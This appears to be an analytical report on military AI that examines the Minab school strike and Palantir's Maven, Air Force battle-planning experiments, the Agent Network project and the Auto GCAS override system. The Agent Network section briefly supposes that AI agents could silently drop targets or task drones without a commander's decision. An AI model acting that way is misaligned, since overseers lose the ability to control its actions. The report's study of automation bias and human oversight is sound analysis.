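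The panel found that US forces had aimed at the school building and had been reckless about whether it was civilian. They were "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", in the words quoted in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, an article for the campaigning website Antiwar.com, says the panel found that the United States had intentionally targeted the school. This is easy to misread as a finding that planners knew the building was full of children and chose it for that reason.

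The White House called the Human Rights Council's work "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the report no credibility, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). As reported there, neither offered another explanation of how the missiles came to hit the school. The panel wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, Shalev reports, so it probably had little first-hand knowledge of how US staff had chosen the target.

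### Old data and the role of software

Analysts had classified the whole site as a military compound years before the war. In 2019 an analyst noticed that part of it had changed and recorded this in a system that was not connected to the main military database that targeting staff use. Nobody corrected the database. Before the war, staff entered the site, still labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility, into Maven along with other potential targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

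Outdated data alone explains much of the error. The school had once been inside the base, which accounts for the wrong label, and missiles hit it along with a dozen other buildings there, as would be expected if planners had used an old plan of the compound. The same error could have happened without any AI, because staff searching the same database by hand would have found the same label. A false alarm by Maven's image-recognition software is a much less likely cause. The officials did not mention one in their reported statements, and the label probably dates from before 2017, when the walls went up and Project Maven had only just begun.

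But old data doesn't explain why nobody caught the mistake before the launch. The officials say that some people at Centcom relied too much on the AI in Maven, and that some expected it to flag stale information or contradictions in the intelligence about a target. The officials could not say why. If the account is right, these people took the absence of a warning to mean that the software had checked the file and found nothing wrong. This form of automation bias is hard to notice because the software has produced no output that anyone could question.

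Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people who know its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but added that people who use such tools often come to understand them in ways that differ from the contract. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags anything that should disqualify it. The function has already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. Maven presumably did not do this before, or did it less well, so staff who counted on such a check were probably wrong to do so.

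According to Reuters' summary of the UN report in The Straits Times, the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and failed to verify it properly. If so, somebody had a new reason to strike, and the old label cannot fully explain the attack. Both accounts could be true if the intelligence placed the commander at "the base" and the old file still counted the school as part of it. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg were closer to the decision than the UN panel, so their account of the data probably deserves more weight, but the Pentagon has published nothing that would settle the matter.

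It is still unclear whether software ranked the site among the first day's targets or a person put it there, whether a language model summarised the file, and whether anyone looked at a recent picture before approving the strike. The Pentagon's assurance that its AI does not select targets autonomously does not answer these questions.

On present evidence, the strike probably would not have happened without the outdated record, and misplaced trust in Maven plausibly contributed to it. The evidence about Maven is weaker because it comes from unnamed officials describing an unpublished report. The military also has some interest in blaming software, as Palantir does in blaming the data. No public evidence suggests that an AI system chose the school and attacked it without human approval.

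### What the law requires when software proposes the target

The law of war imposes three relevant duties on an attacker. Their best-known written form is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the basic duties as binding.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. A building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A school is a civilian object, and it loses its protection only while armed forces are using it for military purposes.

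Proportionality applies once the attacker has a lawful target. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. An attack on a barracks with one caretaker inside might pass this test, but it might fail if the barracks were beside a crowded market.

Precaution is a duty to take care at every stage of an attack. Those who plan one must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and timing that reduce harm to civilians, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military.

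A mistake about distinction also causes errors in the later steps. Because the file described the school as a Guard facility, an estimate of collateral damage would probably have counted only the civilians around the building and treated anyone inside as part of the target. A more accurate missile would then have protected the neighbours but not the pupils.

NDTV reports that the unpublished 2026 targeting doctrine makes commanders responsible for following the law of war, whatever automated tool they use. Legally, then, a recommendation from Maven is information, and a reviewer has to judge how reliable it is. For a building, the reviewer has to find out which record describes it as military and when somebody last confirmed this.

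The reviewer should then look at evidence that does not depend on the label. At Minab, a recent satellite picture would have shown the separate entrance and the playground, and an internet search might have found the school's website. The reviewer must also ask who is likely to be in and around the building at the hour of the attack. If doubt remains, the reviewer needs the authority and the time to take the building off the list. Amnesty International argues that the US authorities "could, and should, have known it was a school building", and the satellite images make this hard to dispute.

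How much checking the law requires depends on what is feasible. The crew of a ship under missile attack may have only seconds, but the planners of Epic Fury had chosen the day of the attack themselves, and the building in Minab could not move. Ten people could have checked recent pictures of 1,000 sites, at ten minutes per site, in about 17 hours. Delay did have a military disadvantage, because the planners were trying to paralyse Iran's forces before Tehran could respond. That is a good reason to attack many targets at once, but not to include a building that nobody had checked recently, since they could have left it for the second day.

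Zand told Fox News that the school served the children of Guard naval personnel, and saw this as evidence that Iran uses civilians as shields. Using human shields is unlawful, but the children are still civilians, and an attacker is still legally required to verify the target and limit the harm when the enemy breaks the law.

### The cuts to the civilian-harm staff

The Pentagon used to have specialists who asked such questions. The Biden administration built up their teams after a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. They could map the civilian surroundings before a strike, judge whether civilians were likely to be there and work out options with less risk to them.

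Hegseth dismantled most of these teams before the war. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he had cut staff across several of them by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Centcom's team went from ten people to one. These figures come from unnamed sources, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published its own.

No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site. The officials attributed this to the cuts and to a decision not to involve the specialists in planning. Review by the specialists was not compulsory, though it had become routine in recent years. Given the decision, a full team might have been left out too. Still, one person could not have done much, since spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 sites would take one person more than four working weeks. Ten people would need about 17 hours each.

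It is uncertain whether the specialists would have saved the school. If they had worked only from the main database, they would have seen the same wrong label as everyone else. But a team mapping the civilian surroundings of a naval base would have had reason to notice a playground inside the old perimeter. Of the missing safeguards the officials describe, this one seems the most likely to have worked.

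Cooper has since told Congress that Centcom was working on reducing civilian harm, and in October the command held a symposium on the subject at its headquarters. The Straits Times, which describes both, mentions no promise to restore the lost posts.

### Does AI reduce civilian harm or increase it?

The Minab strike provides evidence for both answers. In 2019 an analyst recorded the fact that would have protected the school, but in a system that the targeting staff's database could not reach. Better-connected software could have shown it to them. NDTV reports that several targeting experts therefore want more AI in the process. One of their ideas is to check every target automatically against public sources such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. The check would cost almost nothing per target, and fatigue would not affect its results, even after 900 sites. Palantir's new function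 appears to be a step in this direction.

Such a check can only find what its sources contain. A clinic that opened last month may not be on any public map, and a reviewer who knows that the software has compared the maps may look less carefully. Some of Centcom's staff seem to have made the same mistake, with somewhat less reason for their trust.

Speed could increase harm by leaving less time to check each target and by allowing more strikes. If a staff without AI struck 4,000 targets and got one in 500 wrong, it would make eight mistakes. If AI halved the error rate to one in 1,000 but let the staff strike 13,000 targets, the staff would make 13 mistakes. (All these numbers except the 13,000 are invented.) The campaign would be more dangerous to civilians even though each strike was safer. A supporter of faster targeting could answer that a heavier campaign may end a war sooner and so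 spare people on both sides, but that depends on how the enemy reacts.

If Maven cuts four hours of list-making to ten minutes, commanders can use the time saved to look at recent pictures of each building or to add more buildings to the list. The officials said that before 28 February the administration wanted an overwhelming assault and planners had less time to settle their targets, even with the faster software. The Pentagon has not published an error rate for Epic Fury or any earlier campaign, so outsiders cannot tell whether a target chosen with Maven is more or less likely to be a school than one chosen without it.

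## Tests of machine-made battle plans and of how people use machine advice

The US Air Force has been more open about its experiments with planning software than the Pentagon has about the war against Iran. In a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), which began in April 2025, programmers get about two weeks to build a planning tool, and military staff try it in simulated battles. The tools have produced plans far faster than people, and in one experiment the best tool also made far fewer mistakes. The Air Force has published much less about whether officers notice when a tool gives them a bad plan.

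### From a commander's aim to a course of action

Suppose a commander wants to stop missile attacks on a port, and the staff have found two targets, the launcher by the wood and a radar that warns the enemy of approaching aircraft. A planner lists the available aircraft and weapons, then the constraints, such as fuel, weather, the deadline and a village that bombs must not hit. The planner then makes one course of action by assigning aircraft to targets and adding routes, timing and support.

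Usually several battle plans would work. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force press release (Henley, 2026), quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind DASH, giving the example of a bomber that could approach its target from several directions. Each route has its own risks and may need different support, such as refuelling or attacks on air defences.

A conventional optimiser searches for the combination with the highest score, so somebody first has to turn the commander's aim into numbers. Let the launcher be worth 10 points and the radar 6. A jet carries a heat-seeking missile, which in clear weather has a 90% chance of destroying the launcher or an 80% chance of destroying the radar. A drone with a satellite-guided bomb has chances of 60% and 70%. (All these numbers are invented.) If the jet attacks the launcher and the drone attacks the radar, the expected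 score is

10 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.7 = 13.2.

If both attack the launcher, it survives only if both miss, so the score is 10 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.4) = 9.6. Now suppose thick cloud cuts the heat-seeking missile's chance of hitting either target to 10%.

| Plan | Score in clear weather | Score in thick cloud |
|---|---:|---:|
| Jet attacks launcher, drone attacks radar | 13.2 | 5.2 |
| Jet attacks radar, drone attacks launcher | 10.8 | 6.6 |
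| Both attack launcher | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| Both attack radar | 5.6 | 4.4 |

The plan that was best in clear weather ranks third in cloud. An optimiser with no weather data would still recommend it, with a correctly calculated score of 13.2. A person can check all four plans for two aircraft by hand, but ten aircraft and ten targets can be paired in more than 3.6 million ways, before counting routes and timing, and a computer has a large advantage at that scale.

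A language model can take in the commander's order and the weather report without anyone assigning points, and write out a plan with reasons. It may account for the cloud because the report mentions it. But it produces text that is likely to fit the request, so it may add up the fuel wrongly or send an aircraft that the force doesn't have. Engineers call such inventions hallucinations. They can combine the two methods by having the language model turn the order into scores and limits for an optimiser, which then does the sums properly. But if the model has misinterpreted the order, the optimiser will produce a plan that scores well but serves the wrong aim.

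Simulation can test plans made by people or machines. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) describe a system that their company, the vendor Scale AI, intends to build. Its software agents would run thousands of simulated battles overnight and show planners how often each course of action succeeds. A thousand runs would estimate a 70% success rate to within about three percentage points, but only for the simulated world. If a missile hits half as often in reality as in the simulation, more runs will not reveal the error.

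### What the DASH experiments measured

The Air Force team divides battle management into small decisions and tests software on them one at a time, a scheme it calls the Transformational Model. According to the defence news site Breaking Defense, the scheme breaks an operation down into the friendly, enemy or neutral units a commander could act on, then proposes actions such as striking or resupplying them.

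The first DASH, in April 2025, was about deciding which actions are possible, permissible and desirable. Four companies and a team of military programmers built the tools. US and Canadian air battle managers, who direct aircraft during an operation, worked through a scenario without the tools and then through similar ones with them. In Henley (2025), *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, the officer then leading the team says that average decision time fell sevenfold and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions as people did alone, with errors "on par with human error". If he meant the same error rate, the software must also have produced about three times as many wrong solutions. Some of the gain in speed may have come from practice, since the battle managers always used the tools second.

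DASH 2 followed in the summer. Six companies and one military team had to choose the best weapon for an already identified target. DASH 3, in September, had the same number of teams and added British operators. The teams had to produce complete courses of action for problems that ranged from standard ones, such as planning an airstrike or finding new bases for aircraft after an attack on their own, to stranger ones, such as protecting a disabled navy ship adrift.

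| Experiment | People without the tools | Software | Validity of the software's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | No time published | Teams using it decided seven times faster | Errors on par with people |
| DASH 2 | Three options in about 16 minutes | Ten options in about 8 seconds | On par with people; 70% in one case |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes; 48% valid | Under one minute | 97% for the best tool |

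Officials have given very different figures for the gain in speed in DASH 2. The times in the table come from Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team. By his figures, the software produced a set of options 120 times faster. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compares the time per option instead and gives a figure of 400 times. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) quotes Ohlund as saying 16 times. His figure may include the time people spent reading the options, which would bring the total to about a minute, but this is a guess.

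The number of options may also be less useful than it sounds. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need more than 100 hours to check one tool's output from that hour. In practice the officer will look at the first few, so the order in which the software lists them matters a great deal. Collins reports that the tools ranked their recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent.

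### Plans that would not have worked

Claude told reporters in September 2025 that the machine-made options in DASH 2 "weren't necessarily completely viable". He said, for example, that the software might propose an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloudy skies. The example appears in both The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*.

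This error is an omission rather than the hallucination described in The War Zone's headline. The weapon exists and can destroy the target on a clear day, but the software left out a relevant factor. An officer can catch an invented aircraft by checking the list of real ones, but catching an omission requires thinking of the missing factor without any prompt from the screen, which takes more expertise and is easy to forget under pressure.

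Claude blamed the two-week schedule, saying it had left programmers too little time to build in checks. He expected later versions to do better, but said that a person would have to confirm each plan "for the foreseeable future". The official account of DASH 2 is more favorable. It puts the software's accuracy on par with people's and adds that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Both accounts could be true, because the people may also have made many mistakes. The phrase "would have" suggests that the higher figure is an estimate, not a score the tool achieved.

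### How far to trust the 97%

Officials most like to cite a result from DASH 3, in which the best tool's courses of action were "viable and tactically valid" 97% of the time, compared with 48% for people. Ohlund added that his team saw no hallucinations.

According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), the Air Force evaluated the plans itself. Neither this article nor Henley's release explains what made a plan valid, how many plans the judges scored or whether they knew which ones came from a machine. Judges may be kinder to a neatly formatted plan, or harsher on one they know a computer wrote. Nobody flew the plans, so "valid" means that the judges expected them to work.

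Ohlund acknowledged that the test was hard for people. The organisers deliberately took them outside their normal training and gave them an hour to solve problems involving space, cyber and naval forces as well as aircraft. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience with electronic warfare. The organisers used unclassified data so that the companies could take part without a long security review, but this meant the staff could not rely on the systems and performance figures they knew. Both sides received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including tables of missiles and jammers. People forgot parts of them under stress, while "the computer does not forget", Ohlund said. The computer's memory is an advantage, and staff will also face unfamiliar problems in war, but the 48% probably underestimates what experienced planners can do with their own systems.

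The winning tool also had help from its developers, who had cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted the written guidance into a form their software could use. In a real operation, somebody would have to repeat this work whenever the data changed, and the published planning time of under a minute does not seem to include it.

Another difficulty is that the Air Force compared the best of several tools with typical human performance. Imagine that seven tools are all equally good, each producing valid plans 90% of the time, and that the judges score 30 plans from each. Any one tool has an 18% chance of getting at least 29 right, which is 97%. The chance that at least one of the seven does so is

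1 − 0.82⁷ ≈ 0.75, or about three in four.

The winner's score would then be partly due to luck, and the same tool would probably do a little worse next time. (The 30 plans are an assumption.) Luck of this size can't explain the whole gap between 97% and 48%, so the best tool very likely beat these people on these problems. The Air Force does not seem to have published the other tools' scores.

The organisers of DASH 3 also did not fully include weather in the experiments because of limits in the simulation, Henley writes. They manually announced effects of weather, such as a closed airfield or a delay. A tool could therefore score 97% without working out which sensors can see through cloud, a task Claude said the DASH 2 tools were weak at.

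Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. He also told Breaking Defense that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out.

### Joining the steps together

In May 2026 the Air Force ran an experiment called MASH that combined the decisions it had tested separately. Six companies and a military team again supplied the tools. According to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, the first tool recommends what to do about a target, the second ranks the weapons or other means of doing it, and the third adds the support that each option needs. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), the three tools in the simulations came from different companies, and a program from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed the data between them.

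This arrangement lets the Air Force replace one company's tool without rebuilding the rest, but errors can build up along the chain. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chain is right only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Even if software did all 13 steps of the full model with 97% accuracy on each, about a third of the plans would contain a mistake. A person who checks only the final plan may find the mistake hard to trace. In the cloud example, the third tool might correctly arrange refuelling for a jet whose missile can't detect the target.

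Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could do five or six in that time with the software. He thought the software's options were accurate, but he is one participant, and his team had a week's practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that initial trends showed much faster decisions, though the data were still being analyzed. The Air Force does not appear to have published a validity score for MASH. The DASH series has continued, and Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reported on another experiment in September.

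### Agent Network

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a project to put AI agents to work on battle management and targeting. An agent is software that performs a task on a user's behalf, such as running a scheduled search (Washington Technology, *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026). The DASH tools worked on problems the organisers had set, but Agent Network is meant to scan intelligence and operational systems constantly and present commanders with options when it finds something. It would therefore influence which problems a commander considers as well as the possible answers.

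The Pentagon's AI office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe, and Central and South America. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* names two companies, Palantir and Lumbra. Palantir also builds most of Maven, and Lumbra is a newer company that makes software for coordinating agents. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, the first uses will include "predictive targeting", which presumably means forecasting where a target will be or what it will do next. Units are eventually meant to share one network of agents instead of each building its own tools.

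The Pentagon gives its usual assurance that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously. The announcement does not mention whether an agent may send a drone to look at a vehicle, drop a weak candidate from a target list or have another agent draft the strike order. Read narrowly, the assurance would allow all three. If an agent wrongly drops a launcher from the list, the commander never gets to decide whether to strike it. Scale AI already proposes something similar to sending a drone for a closer look, an alert system that automatically calls in a better sensor when a poor one detects something odd.

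Descriptions of the human role vary too. The Pentagon promises that commanders will be in charge of every decision, which sounds like a human in the loop. MeriTalk describes people in "supervisory roles", which could equally mean a human on the loop.

Stanley (2026) told the House of Representatives in May that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines in the Iran campaign "from days into seconds". A few seconds is too short for an officer to read a target file, look at a recent picture and consider who lives nearby. Either the figure covers only the software's share of the work, or people did very little checking.

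The Pentagon promised to test Agent Network rigorously throughout development and fielding. As far as is publicly known, it has not reported any results since June or announced that any command is using the network. The June announcement described the network as launched, but mostly covered what it will do.

### What officers do with a machine's plan

DASH is meant to test people and machines together, but its best-known figure, 97%, covers only the tool's own recommendations. Officers using the tool might do better, by catching the other 3%, or worse, by changing good plans into bad ones. DASH 1 and DASH 2 did compare people using software with people working without it. The Air Force's human-performance researchers also collected data on workload and teamwork during DASH 2, and the Department of War reports that the findings "confirmed" that AI can speed up decisions with humans at the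 centre. The department does not report how often the operators accepted an unworkable plan.

Imagine two officers who each approve 95% of the workable plans that software gives them. The careful one approves 20% of the unworkable plans, and the other, who has a strong automation bias, approves 80% of them. The table shows what happens when each of them reviews 1,000 plans from a weaker tool and 1,000 from a better one. (The officers are invented, and the tools have the validity rates that officials gave for DASH 2 and DASH 3.)

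| Workable plans from the tool | Bad plans the careful officer approves | Bad plans the biased officer approves | Approved plans that work, careful officer | Approved plans that work, biased officer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 70% | 60 | 240 | 92% | 73% |
| 97% | 6 | 24 | 99% | 97% |

The biased officer's results are visibly poor with the weaker tool. With the better tool, 97% of the plans this officer approves will work, so a superior who looks only at results may see nothing wrong, even though the officer still approves four out of five bad plans. If the tool gets worse, perhaps because the weather changes or the enemy does something new, the officer will approve most of the additional bad plans. Researchers can't tell the two officers apart from a team's overall accuracy alone. They have to count separately what people do with the bad plans.

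The published evidence on this is mostly anecdotal. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, told Henley that she was sceptical at first but came to trust the software more as she used it. She called some of its outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. That seems a sensible way to use the software, because she expected to finish the plan herself. Greater trust is an improvement only if the software is reliable enough to justify it, but Henley presents it as a success in itself. An officer who has seen 30 good plans in a row has reason to trust the next one, but may also read it less carefully.

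People can also trust software too little. The War Zone describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. If the assistant was sound, he gave up its help needlessly. A headquarters that responds to automation bias by telling staff to distrust the software may cause more errors of this kind.

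The unpublished 2026 targeting doctrine includes an appendix on past difficulties with automation. NDTV quotes it as saying, "Automation is not a replacement for human thinking or proactive communications." This is good advice, but it doesn't help a tired officer decide which of 300 options to doubt.

### Helping officers catch a bad plan

A tool could show a confidence score for each plan. The score would be useful only if about nine in ten of the plans marked 90% worked. Even then, it may be wrong when an officer most needs it. The optimiser that had no data on the cloud would have given the heat-seeking missile the same score as on a clear day. A list of sources would probably help more, but only if the officer had time to read it and could ask about a blank entry for weather or a target record last checked nine years ago. The published accounts of the 2025 DASH experiments and MASH describe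 no comparison between officers who had such information and officers who did not.

Trainers could slip plans with known faults in among the ordinary ones and count how many faults each officer caught. Fifty planted faults would be enough to tell a careful officer from a biased one, while a tool that gets 97% of plans right would have to produce nearly 1,700 plans to make 50 mistakes of its own. The risk is that officers learn to spot the trainers' favourite faults, such as too little fuel, and still miss the ones the software makes. MASH came fairly close to this method, because its operators had to look for weaknesses in the tools and report them to developers sitting behind them. But people ordered to find faults will look harder than people ordered to finish a plan in ten minutes, so MASH did not test how well officers catch errors in ordinary work.

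Software or people could provide an independent second check. A simple program with fixed rules could reject every plan that uses an infrared weapon in thick cloud, provided it gets its weather data from a separate source. The Air Force could also run two companies' planning tools side by side and send any disagreement to an officer. The data-sharing software used in MASH should make this easier. As with Maven's sensors, using two tools would only help if they did not make the same mistakes, for example by reading the same faulty table.

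Human reviewers are most independent if they make their own plan before seeing the machine's. People took about 19 minutes to make a plan in DASH 3, so doing this every time would cancel most of the time saved. Commanders could instead require it for a random sample of plans and for every attack near civilians. The Air Force's accounts do not report a trial of any of these checks.

Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks and attacks those of enemies, is trying a more gradual approach with its own AI agents, which are separate from Agent Network. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, says in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) that staff check the agents' work daily, retrain them where necessary and decide which tasks they might do alone. He says all the work has a human in the loop for now. This approach depends on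 frequent evidence of whether an agent was right. Staff defending a network under constant attack may get that evidence every day, but officers supervising a battle-planning agent would have to rely mainly on exercises until a war began.

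## Automatic ground collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is software on F-16 and F-35 fighters that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It pulls the aircraft up and then returns control to the pilot. Unlike the planning tools in the DASH experiments, which need an officer to accept their advice, Auto GCAS has to act without approval because a pilot who needs it may be unconscious.

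*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out while turning his F-16 at nearly 9 g (nine times the force of gravity). The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another jet, radioed him three times to recover. At about the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

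Auto GCAS uses no machine learning, as *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out. Engineers wrote its rules by hand and gave it only one escape manoeuvre, which makes its behaviour easier to test. It is an example of run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor overrides a more complex controller, here the pilot, when a safety limit is near. Auto GCAS is probably the most trusted machine override in US service, and therefore the best evidence that people will let software overrule them in an emergency.

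### From terrain map to pull-up

*Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009) describes the steps. Skoog managed the project at NASA, which developed the system with the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin.

The software first needs the aircraft's position, speed and attitude (which way it is pointing and how far it is banked). The jet's existing navigation equipment supplies these, so Auto GCAS requires no extra sensors. A stored digital map gives the height of the ground at each point on a grid.

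The software then scans the part of the map that the aircraft could reach, groups the points by distance and keeps only the highest in each group. This reduces the terrain to a single line showing height against distance. The method is cautious because it treats a peak slightly to one side as if it were straight ahead. But if the scan is too wide, a jet flying safely along a valley will appear to be heading for the valley's walls.

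Next, the software predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to escape now. It allows for a short delay while the controls respond, then assumes the aircraft rolls until its wings are level, pulls up at 5 g and climbs away. The roll has to come first because lift acts at right angles to the wings, so pulling hard while upside down would send the jet into the ground faster. The model accounts for the aircraft's weight, payload and available thrust.

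The software compares this escape path with the terrain line, adding a buffer for errors in the map, the position and the prediction. As long as the escape path clears the buffer, the pilot still has room to escape and Auto GCAS does not intervene, even if the jet is diving straight at a hillside. It takes over when the escape path is about to enter the buffer. A system that checked only the jet's current course would interrupt every diving attack.

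The jet then rolls and pulls up. The software keeps control until the aircraft's course clears the terrain, and the pilot receives a signal when the manoeuvre begins and ends. The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre at any time and is therefore on the loop, but a pilot who has lost consciousness is out of the loop.

### How much height a pull-up needs

Let V be the aircraft's speed, g the acceleration of gravity and γ the dive angle below the horizon. The load factor n is lift divided by weight, so n is 5 in a 5 g pull. Part of the lift only offsets gravity, and the rest bends the flight path upwards. The dive angle therefore shrinks at a rate of g(n − cos γ)/V, while the aircraft loses height at a rate of V sin γ. Dividing the second rate by the first gives the height lost for each small change in angle:

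V² sin γ / (g(n − cos γ)).

Adding this up from the original dive angle to level flight gives

height lost = (V²/g) × ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1)).

At 500 knots, or 257 metres per second, V²/g is about 6,747 metres. In a 30-degree dive with n = 5, the logarithm is ln(4.134/4) = 0.0329, so the aircraft loses about 222 metres of height in the pull-up. In a 60-degree dive, the logarithm is ln(4.5/4) = 0.1178, so it loses about 795 metres. Doubling the dive angle makes the height loss more than three and a half times as large, because the aircraft has further to turn and is falling more steeply as it turns.

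The jet also falls before the pull begins. The table adds one second for the controls to respond and the wings to roll level. This figure is invented, and it would be too short for a jet that starts upside down.

| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Total with a one-second delay | Height lost in 1.5 seconds of diving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30° | 222 m | about 350 m | 193 m |
| 60° | 795 m | about 1,020 m | 334 m |
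| 90° | 1,506 m | about 1,760 m | 386 m |

Speed has a large effect because the formula squares it. At 400 knots, the 30-degree pull-up takes only 142 metres.

The formula assumes that the aircraft keeps a constant speed, reaches 5 g instantly and has flat ground below it. A real jet takes time to reach 5 g, and if the ground ahead is rising, the jet has to keep pulling up past level flight into a climb. Auto GCAS therefore calculates the path step by step instead of using a single formula.

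At 9 g the 30-degree recovery would take 112 metres, about half the height needed at 5 g. But a 9 g pull could injure a pilot who is slumped forward or has not braced, and one aim of the flight tests was to check that recoveries stayed within what a pilot's body can take. The choice of 5 g was probably a compromise between saving height and protecting the pilot.

### Why preventing collisions comes last

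The designers' first priority was to do no harm, followed by not impeding the pilot in carrying out the mission, and then preventing collisions. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that this order looks strange for a collision avoidance system, but say it was critical in getting people to accept the system.

"Do no harm" covers cases when the pull-up itself would be dangerous. If the inertial navigation system failed, for example, the software might roll a level jet onto its back and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore monitors the equipment it relies on and does not act if any of it has failed. It also stays off during aerial refuelling, when a sudden climb could make the jet hit the tanker above.

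The software does not act at very low speed either, because the wings can't produce enough lift for the pull-up. Maximum lift grows with the square of speed. For example, if a jet needed at least 130 knots to hold level flight, it would need about 290 knots to pull 5 g. Attempting a pull-up below the minimum speed could send the aircraft out of control close to the ground.

The second requirement rules out automatic pull-ups during landing. It also means the pilot can turn the system off or choose between two levels of protection. The normal level has large buffers, while the other has smaller buffers that allow low flying but give less protection.

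Under this ranking, Auto GCAS will sometimes let an aircraft crash when it might have saved it. For example, if the navigation system fails while the pilot is unconscious, the software does nothing. The case for accepting this is that on almost every flight the pilot is awake and the aircraft is in no danger. Software that put preventing collisions first would act on doubtful data during many of those flights, and could easily kill more pilots than it saved.

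### Keeping false alarms rare

Pilots call an unwanted intervention by the system a nuisance. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) uses the word for interventions that are unnecessary, badly timed or disruptive, and warns that they damage trust. In a psychological study of the system's introduction, one pilot said that pilots would probably switch it off after a single false "fly-up", a pull-up when there was no danger of collision.

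Real emergencies are so rare that even a low rate of false alarms would swamp them, as with the missile launchers among 10,000 objects. Suppose a fleet flies 200,000 hours a year and one jet a year is truly about to hit the ground. If the software made one false fly-up in every 1,000 hours, pilots would experience 200 false ones for each real one. (These numbers are invented.)

The designers' main way of avoiding nuisance fly-ups was to delay the automatic recovery. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at different speeds, dive angles and bank angles, pulled up when the approach became uncomfortable, and then rated their timing and anxiety. From these ratings, the researchers decided that a fly-up is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still prevent a crash. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so the system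 should almost never activate when the pilot is alert.

Skoog argues that time is a better measure than distance because it accounts for the aircraft's dive angle and speed. In the table above, an aircraft flying at 500 knots loses 193 metres of height in 1.5 seconds in a 30-degree dive, but 334 metres in a 60-degree dive. A fixed height limit would therefore trigger recovery too early in the shallower dive or too late in the steeper one.

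Waiting leaves only those 1.5 seconds to absorb any errors in the map, the position and the prediction, so the developers tested the system for a long time. By 2009 they had spent 22 years on it with a modified F-16, and more than 40 pilots had taken part in over 2,500 automatic recoveries. In 1995 the system saved the test aircraft from a crash. For the next tests, which covered dives of up to 90 degrees, the crews planned to start with a margin of at least four seconds and work down to three, two and then 1.5, stopping if they became uncomfortable.

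Pilots also trusted the system because the roll and pull is what they learn to do in training, so they understand what the jet is doing when it takes over. The off switch increased their trust too, according to Hobbs and colleagues, who report strongly positive views among pilots. But the Air Force does not appear to have published how often pilots turn the system off.

The designers of Auto GCAS could define exactly what counted as a needless intervention, because they could calculate when an escape would stop working. Officers using Maven or a planning tool have no equivalent of the 1.5-second limit, because nobody can calculate the last moment at which an officer would have noticed a school.

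### Aircraft saved and aircraft lost

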